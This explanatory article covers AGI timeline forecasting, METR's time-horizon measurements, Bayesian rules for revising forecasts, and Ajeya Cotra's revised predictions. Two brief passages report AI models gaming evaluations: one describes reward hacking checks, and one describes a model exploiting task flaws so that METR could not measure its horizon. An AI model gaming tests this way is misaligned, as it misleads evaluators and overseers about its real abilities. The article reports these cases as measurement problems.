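# How AI evaluators and forecasters revise their AGI timelines, and how useful timeline models are

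## What an AI timeline is and what evaluators measure

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around estimates of when AGI will arrive, but they have no agreed method for making them. Forecasters draw on trends in computing power, test results, surveys of specialists and their own experience with AI systems. Evaluators, who build and run tests of what AI systems can do, also have timelines, and they often see the measurements before anyone else.

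### Timelines as probability distributions

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years, and a single year only summarizes that spread. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. The remaining 49% is spread over later years, with no more than 5% in any one year, and a small chance that AGI never arrives. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the total probability reaches 50%, is 2031, because the total is 45% by the end of 2030 and 51% by the end of 2031.

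Most timelines have a median later than their mode, because AGI cannot arrive before today but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades, which creates a long tail of late dates. The forecaster in the example can therefore say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not exist by the end of 2030. New information can also change the median without changing the mode. If the same forecaster became more worried about obstacles and moved 13 percentage points of probability from 2029–2031 to the 2040s, the median would move at least three years later and the mode would stay at 2028.

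### Milestones

The word "AGI" has no fixed meaning. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses it for AI capable of replacing most workers, or at least most remote workers, and other writers set the bar higher or lower. Forecasters who want comparable answers name a more exact milestone. Five of them recur in the debate:

- 95% of 2023's remote jobs automatable: AI systems could do 95% of the jobs that people did remotely in 2023. Fixing the year stops the list of jobs from shifting as AI changes the labour market. The test is ability, so people may still hold the jobs when the date arrives.
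- Automated Coder (AC): an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, uses this milestone in its current work.
- Superhuman coder (SC): a similar and somewhat stronger coding milestone from the same group's April 2025 forecasts. Here AI does the coding part of AI research as well as a company's best engineer, at much higher speed and in many copies.
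- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the AI Futures Project's working definition of AGI.
- Full AI R&D automation: AI systems do all the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, with no need for human researchers.

Coding is one part of AI research, and AI research is one part of intellectual work, so a person can consistently expect AC in 2029 and TED-AI in 2033. Two people who name those two years can also fully agree, if one means AC and the other means TED-AI. They can also name different years and agree if one quotes a mode and the other a median, or if one means the first system inside a laboratory and the other means a product on sale. The exact wording of a milestone matters too, because "near-full" automation of AI research leaves out the last few kinds of work, which may take the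 longest to automate.

### METR and the time horizon

Much of the measurement behind current timelines comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. METR's staff split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to provide outside evaluations of leading models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies supply most of its money. The major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, and it accepts no payment for evaluating their models. The companies still have some influence over what is published. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, Anthropic could review and edit the draft summary before METR approved the final text. The AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's, so the views of the field's evaluators and forecasters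 are unlikely to be fully independent.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, cannot show a long trend because models soon score near the maximum, and scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. The time horizon addresses this problem because human working time, as Second Thoughts explains, puts very different tests on a common scale.

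The procedure starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR draws them from three sets. SWAA contains single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST contains a broad range of longer software problems. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours. Every task comes with the instructions needed to do it and a success criterion that a computer can check.

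METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's time. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or timings from its quality checks.

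The model attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, and adjusts the set-up using a small batch of practice tasks. METR then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main suite. Earlier measurements used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model obtains the score without doing the task as intended. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

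Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. With *h* at one hour and β at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

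The horizon is measured in human hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster, so it does not show how long an AI system can work unattended. Success also varies between tasks near the horizon, so a model does not have an even chance on each one. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

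### How fast the horizon grows

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release (METR, 2026). The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It follows a correction METR made to its analysis in March, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
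|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

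This growth is roughly exponential, so it can be summarized by its doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. The most widely used figures are 212 days (about seven months) for 2019 to 2025 and 118 days (about four months) since 2024. Both depend on the choice of tasks and starting date. On the enlarged suite, METR obtained 196 days for the whole period (using older results for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) divided the record by calendar year and got about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. All these estimates show recent growth to be faster than the long-run average, but they differ on how much faster.

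Forecasts that extend this trend depend heavily on the doubling time. The best measured models had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Reaching 167 hours, one month of full-time human work, would take about 5.1 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 35 months, until autumn 2028. At four months, it would take about 20 months, until summer 2027. The starting point is also uncertain, and across the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the slower rate would give 26 to 41 months.

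Nine months after the original time horizon study appeared, one of its main authors wrote in a METR note that the slope of the long-run trend was the important result and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports that ranking. It reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test.

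Another objection is that some doublings of the horizon are much easier than others, while an exponential trend treats them all as equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere, so a model moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may therefore come from how the horizon is measured, which is a reason to treat the 89-day figure with more caution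 than the 196-day one.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the model's 50% point, and during 2026 it ran low on tasks that models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon, and Lee concluded that the jump to 12 hours could be real acceleration or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

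The human completion times for long tasks are also less reliable than those for short ones. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks it expects to take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, they would distort the part of the trend that recent models determine. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned that the organisation could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 for this reason.

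Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. From this point on, a single headline figure is of little use for judging the strongest models.

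METR has responded by changing what it tests. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks over ten business days to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another asked the model to assess conceptual arguments. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included some tasks far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended.

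Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays the results of that update from MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially on work where a computer can check the answer. Models are weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, though. METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

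### What the metric leaves out

Besides noting the width of its intervals, METR cautions that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, it found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also cautions that the human times come from people who are new to each task. A two-hour task in the suite is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project might need much less time.

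Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a manager cannot necessarily hand over ten-hour tasks to a system with a ten-hour horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but calculates it from the same two-parameter curve, so it is not fully independent evidence. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 varied tasks in each length range, almost none of them faulty, and no such collection exists. According to the note by the study's author, doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI takes over, since a system that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

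Month-long horizons are also hard to interpret. Every task in the original suite is self-contained, but most human projects of that length involve colleagues, managers and changing goals. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it cannot tell from its data whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only under supervision.

Records from real work suggest how large the gap may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A logistic curve through the two October figures puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a little over two hours, well below the 12 hours that METR measured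 for a model released in February. The March figures give about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of around five months. Two points per curve is thin evidence, but it suggests that this task length is far shorter in daily research than on METR's tasks and is growing at a similar rate.

Naam takes a harsher view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding that at the 80% success level, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart would predict. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is widening. Both readings can be true if models are improving quickly at doing a task sometimes but slowly at doing it dependably. The horizon needed for a milestone such as AC therefore depends heavily on whether the hours are measured on a test suite or on a company's own projects.

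### Two kinds of timeline model

Getting from these measurements to a date requires a model, and people use the phrase "timeline model" for two things. One is a researcher's own understanding of which abilities will come first, what will slow progress down, and how far test results carry over to useful work. It can include things that nobody has measured, and the researcher may never have written it down. The other is an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs, such as growth rates and thresholds, into an arrival date. The term suits the calculation better because outsiders can inspect it, change an input and see how the date changes.

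The calculation that ran from five hours to 167 is about as simple as a timeline calculation can be. In February 2026 a METR researcher published a more detailed model of when AI research will be almost fully automated, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Larger models can include the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, or superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Forecasters still have to choose the inputs, and where data are missing they rely on their own mental picture of AI progress. Many also adjust the output for whatever the model leaves out, and call the result their all-things-considered forecast.

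## How a forecast should move when evidence arrives

Probability theory limits how a person's beliefs about the date of AGI can reasonably change when a new measurement comes out, though nobody can calculate the date from the theory alone. Those limits provide a standard for judging real revisions. They describe a Bayesian, someone who responds to evidence by shifting probability toward the hypotheses that best predicted it.

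### Conservation of expected evidence

The main limit is conservation of expected evidence, a name that comes from Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. For a hypothesis H and a possible result E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

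where P(H|E) is the probability of H if E happens. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 30% chance and thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's models will beat the long-run trend. If beating the trend would raise her to 45%, then failing to beat it must lower her to 20%, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. She cannot count a high score as a sign that AGI is near and dismiss a low score as a fault in the test. Yudkowsky's example of this error comes from a priest's account of witch trials in 1631, in which accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof of a witch's cunning.

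A forecaster's expected change must be zero, but the possible moves up and down need not be the same size. If she is 90% sure that the next model will pass a certain test, and a pass would raise her forecast from 30% to 31%, then a failure must lower it to 21%. She can therefore predict that her next update will probably be a small step up. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith uses a similar example to correct the claim, which people sometimes make, that a rational forecaster can never predict the direction of an update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99.

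For the same reason, a run of small updates in one direction is weak evidence of bad forecasting, as Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. If a candidate is a 60% favourite, the next piece of news will probably be good for them. If good news is twice as likely as bad news, good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, so the expected forecast stays at 60%.

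Large moves are harder to justify. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that her probability will grow *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI by 2029 a 5% chance should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 10%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 50%. If many sceptics jump from 5% to 50%, they may all have started too low, or they may have started with the right probability and then seen the same surprising news.

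### What the time horizon study implied for AGI

Conservation of expected evidence came up in an argument about METR's original time horizon study, which projected that within about five years AI systems could do many software tasks that take a person a month. Second Thoughts argued that this was little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. One reader objected that a 20-year projection would surely have lengthened people's timelines, so a projection of five years, or perhaps two and a half on the recent faster trend, had to shorten them.

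The objection is right that the study could not be irrelevant in every case. Whether five years should shorten a particular person's timeline depends on what that person expected, as the same reader acknowledged. Imagine two forecasters, Ana and Ben, who agree on what each possible projection would imply for AGI but disagree about which one the study will produce:

| Projected wait for month-long tasks | Chance of AGI by 2032 in that case | Ana's probability of this projection | Ben's probability of this projection |
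|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 years | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 years | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Before the study, Ana gives AGI by 2032 a 26% chance and Ben gives it 46%. When the answer turns out to be five years, both move to 30%. Ana's timeline shortens and Ben's lengthens, and neither has made a mistake. Another participant in the discussion, who had built a timeline model, suggested a similar pattern for real readers. People who gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower their estimate a little, people at 20–25% should stay about where they were, and people at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

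The two sides disagree about the second column of the table. If month-long software tasks are so far from general ability that it hardly matters when AI systems can do them, then the three figures in that column are close together and the study is weak evidence about AGI. Second Thoughts gave reasons to think so, including that the tasks were tidy and that 50% success is far from mastery. Its critic thought that AI systems completing month-long projects would make AGI within a few years much more plausible, which implies that the figures are far apart. Both agreed that the study counted against AGI by 2027.

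### Why a median can rightly slip every year

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, but not to the median arrival date, which most people quote.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.9^*n*, which falls to one half after 6.6 years, so her median is mid-2033. If 2027 passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 10%, so her median is again 6.6 years away, in mid-2034. Her median moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI, although she has made no error and has learned nothing new about the pace of AI research.

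Her probability for a fixed date behaves as the rule requires. At the start of 2027, she gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. There is a 90% chance that 2027 passes without AGI, which would lower that probability to 61%, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is still 65%. Her mean date, which starts 9.5 years away, also stays the same on average, because it has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving about nine years earlier. But her median moves about three and a half months later each year on average, because an arrival would bring it forward by only about six years, too little to offset the likely one-year delay.

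According to Lewis, forecasters on prediction platforms regularly lower their forecasts on questions of the form "will this happen before that date?" simply because time has passed. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) gives a formula for the adjustment. If an event is equally likely to happen in each year that it hasn't yet happened, and *q* is the current chance that it will miss a deadline *T* years away, then after *t* years without the event that chance becomes *q*^((*T*−*t*)/*T*). By this formula, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance within four years should lower that to about 41% after one year without AGI. Forecasts on questions that resolve on a fixed day, such as who will win an election, need no such adjustment.

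Real timelines seldom assume a constant yearly chance of AGI. If the chance rises over time, as it does when a forecast clusters around one date, a year without AGI moves the median later by less than a year. If the forecaster is unsure how high the chance is, a year without AGI also suggests that it is low, and the median moves later by more than a year. New models appear every few months, so forecasters still get plenty of other evidence in a year without AGI. A median that keeps moving later could reflect a persistent bias or just the passage of time without AGI. Readers can tell which only if they know what the forecaster expected to see by now.

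### How much a probability should move in total

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a forecaster should change her mind over a long series of updates. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this limit into a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1−*p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

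The proof is short. When a probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q*−*p*)² − [*p*(1−*p*) − *q*(1−*q*)] = (2*p*−1)(*p*−*q*)

The factor (2*p*−1) is fixed before the evidence arrives, and *p*−*q* averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the whole expression averages zero too.

Consider a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each of the three changes is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared, so her total movement is 0.27. Under the equality, total movement should on average match the fall in uncertainty, but her uncertainty rose by 0.09, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

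This path still cannot show that she is irrational, because the equality holds only on average, across all the paths her beliefs might have taken. Carlsmith's limit indicates how unusual her path is. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%. From there, she has at most a 62.5% chance of falling back to 20%, and then at most a 40% chance of returning to 50%. The product is 10%, so up to one in ten perfectly rational forecasters could swing this much if the evidence arrived in the right pattern. A critic who searched a dozen records for the most erratic one could easily find such a path.

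Augenblick and Rabin give cut-offs for a single person, but these are very loose. A Bayesian forecaster who starts at 50% and continues until the answer is known has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. They suspect that the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, their formula gives a cut-off of 2.18, which would take 25 swings of 30 percentage points to reach. There is no cut-off for too little movement in a single record, because a rational forecaster may move toward certainty in tiny steps.

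The test becomes useful when it pools many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to news and neglecting what one knew before it both produce excess movement. Careless reporting can too, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once they removed very rapid fluctuations.

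A similar test for dates needs more information. A probability has a natural scale from 0 to 1, but a date has none, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be the likely result of some rational process. A mean date can be tested only if the forecaster also states how uncertain she is, because a rational forecaster's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in her variance. A list of medians such as 2035, 2029 and 2033 is not enough to tell whether she moved too much.

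The same arithmetic suggests how often a forecaster should update. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of the time horizon study, worked it out in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty, since the initial uncertainty of 0.25 divided by the squared step of 0.0001 is 2,500. Over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. With five-point steps, the average falls to 100 steps, or less than one a month.

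Critics replied that the evidence may not arrive so evenly. If the only informative event were the outcome itself, a forecaster would drift by about a tenth of a point each week and then perhaps make one very large jump. That pattern also satisfies the rule. But AI companies release models and test results throughout the year, so frequent small changes, with occasional larger ones, seem more reasonable for someone who follows the field closely.

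### A worked update on one measurement

The size of an update depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months later Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Suppose a forecaster treats the five-hour horizon as exact and gives even odds to doubling times of seven months and four months. With a seven-month doubling time, the new model's horizon would be 5 × 2^(2.5/7), or 6.4 hours. With a four-month doubling time, it would be 5 × 2^(2.5/4), or 7.7 hours. The predictions are close because only 2.5 months have passed.

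She then needs to estimate the measurement error. For simplicity, she can assume it is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the reading follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of 5.3 and 66, the ends of the 95% interval, differ by 2.52. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.64. On this logarithmic scale, the 12-hour reading is 0.98 standard deviations above the seven-month prediction and 0.69 above the four-month prediction.

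The height of a bell curve at *z* standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2). This gives 0.62 for the seven-month rate and 0.79 for the four-month rate, so the reading was about 1.27 times as likely under the faster rate. This moves the odds from even to 1.27 to 1 in favour of the faster rate, raising its probability from 50% to 56%. Her average wait for a horizon of one working month falls by less than a month.

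A reading of seven hours would have left the odds unchanged, and one of about four hours would have lowered the probability of the faster rate to 44%. To learn much more, she needs either a narrower interval or a longer gap between measurements. After a full year, the slower rate would give 16 hours and the faster rate 40. A reading of 40 hours with the same relative error would then raise the probability of the faster rate from 50% to about 72%.

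The 56% figure depends on some simplifications. The published interval is lopsided on a logarithmic scale, and both predictions lie on its narrower, lower side. Using only that side to estimate the error would raise the figure to about 64%. METR notes that its intervals allow for a new set of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of the error, so comparing them is somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Uncertainty about the five-hour starting point has the opposite effect.

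Neither rate predicted 12 hours, which would require a doubling time of about two months. A careful forecaster would already have given growth that fast some probability. If she had given it 10% and split the rest evenly between the other two rates, the measurement would raise it only to about 14%, because the interval is wide enough to be fairly compatible with all three.

The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 failed so few long tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), of the 19 software tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote the post, revised her forecast much further than this calculation would suggest, partly because of impressive AI software projects outside the test suite. A Bayesian should count such evidence too, but as a separate update with its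 own uncertainty.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A reading that is only 1.27 times as likely under one hypothesis as under another is a weak signal, even if the new point looks dramatic on a chart, so people will tend to overreact to it.

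Forecasters also have to separate changes in AI from changes in how it is measured. When METR switched to a larger task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on the new suite and recent ones scored higher. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not improved. The new estimates may still be more accurate than the old ones.

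### Results an evaluator already expected

How far a forecaster should move also depends on how surprised she is. Rearranging the conservation rule gives

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(not E) × [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)]

The left side, the update after seeing E, equals the gap between the forecaster's probability if E happens and her probability if it doesn't, multiplied by the chance she had given to E not happening. Suppose AGI by 2032 would be 20 percentage points more likely if a model passes a test than if it fails. If the model passes, a forecaster who gave a pass a 10% chance should raise her probability of AGI by 2032 by 18 points. The increase should be 10 points for a forecaster who gave a pass a 50% chance, and 2 points for one who gave it 90%.

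By the time a result is published, the evaluator should have even less left to learn. She has usually used the model, watched the practice runs and seen the first scores, so she has already updated in small steps over days or weeks. On publication day she knows the score, so P(not E) is zero and the formula gives no update. Readers who see the result for the first time that day may rightly update a lot. Testing whether evaluators respond to their own measurements therefore requires comparing their forecasts from before testing began with their forecasts afterwards.

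People often react strongly to things they had already predicted. Carlsmith describes feeling a sudden shift in belief when he opened a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, although he would have given a very high probability to seeing such a thing eventually. His surprise showed that his earlier, more abstract forecast had not fully accounted for what he expected to happen. Evaluators risk reacting the same way when they watch a model do something that a trend line had long implied.

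A forecaster can decide in advance how she would respond to each result by writing down her probability of AGI by 2032 if the best horizon passes 100 hours next year, and her probability if it doesn't. She can then check that the average, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, matches the number she gives today. Carlsmith did something similar with his estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they arrived. He realised that he would be far more worried than that if he were actually facing such systems, and concluded that 5% was too low. Correcting this inconsistency was a legitimate reason to revise his forecast, even though he had no new evidence.

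## What people who build evaluations have predicted and revised

To judge whether evaluators revise their timelines sensibly, outsiders need forecasts that the evaluators wrote down before the results came in. METR's staff have published only a few. The fullest record is from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the influential 2020 AI timelines report *Biological Anchors* before she joined METR. Several of her colleagues have described their views in interviews, and one has polled the staff.

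### Cotra's predictions for 2025

On 13 December 2024, Cotra answered 11 survey questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Five were about benchmark scores, four about the categories of dangerous capability that OpenAI tracks, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public attention to AI. She scored her answers in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She did well on the OpenAI categories and slightly overestimated public attention. She made larger errors on benchmarks, where she expected too much progress, and on revenue, which she greatly underestimated.

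The one clear exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 2% when Cotra made her forecast, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%.

Cotra predicted that the leading companies' annualized revenue (December's revenue times 12) would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. The starting figure, which came from the survey, may explain part of the error. A friend who looked into it put 2024 revenue at about $6.4 billion. Applying Cotra's growth factor of about 3.8 to that figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, which is about 20% too low instead of 44%.

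In her forecasts for 2025, Cotra overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated how useful AI would be in practice, the opposite of the mistake people are conventionally thought to make. She felt she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but could not check because she had not registered clear predictions. Her 2025 record is too small to establish a lasting bias in either direction. A single slow or fast year for AI would push all five benchmark forecasts off in the same direction, so they provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

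### From 24 hours to more than 100

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her predictions for the end of that year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure well, probably around 40 hours. The longest reported horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

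On 20 February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. Cotra then revised her forecast on Planned Obsolescence, ten months before it was due to resolve. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail at 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. She guessed that the horizon would then be over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if METR could measure it.

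Cotra traced her error to remembering the seven-month doubling time as "two doublings a year", which turns five hours into 20. She then raised the answer to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. She took the faster 118-day doubling time seriously but didn't work out what it implied, and she mostly ignored the pace of 2025 alone, when the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. She also counted growth from the start of January, which left out the weeks after Opus 4.5 was released on 24 November. The table shows the horizon that each rate gives for the end of 2026, starting from five hours. Cotra calculated the middle column, and the last column adds the weeks she left out.

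| Doubling time | Counting from 1 January | Counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (2019 to 2025) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days (since 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months (2025 alone) | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Both faster rates give a horizon above 40 hours, her 80th percentile. She could have calculated this in January, so much of her revision corrected an oversight and did not depend on the new model. This makes the size of the revision easier to defend, because the 12-hour measurement was too noisy to justify a large change by itself.

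However, no figure in the table reaches 100 hours. Growth at the 2025 pace would reach 100 hours only if it started from 12 hours in February, and Cotra said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She also pointed to the large software projects that AI agents had recently completed, and she had a new argument about long tasks.

The argument is that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides fairly well, and teams always divide projects that take years. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project well might take two months. But her colleague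 Tom Cunningham had suggested that the time a large team needs may be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs. The two had been similar for the tasks in METR's suite but were about to diverge. If Cunningham is right, the time horizon measured in single-person hours should start to grow superexponentially at about this point.

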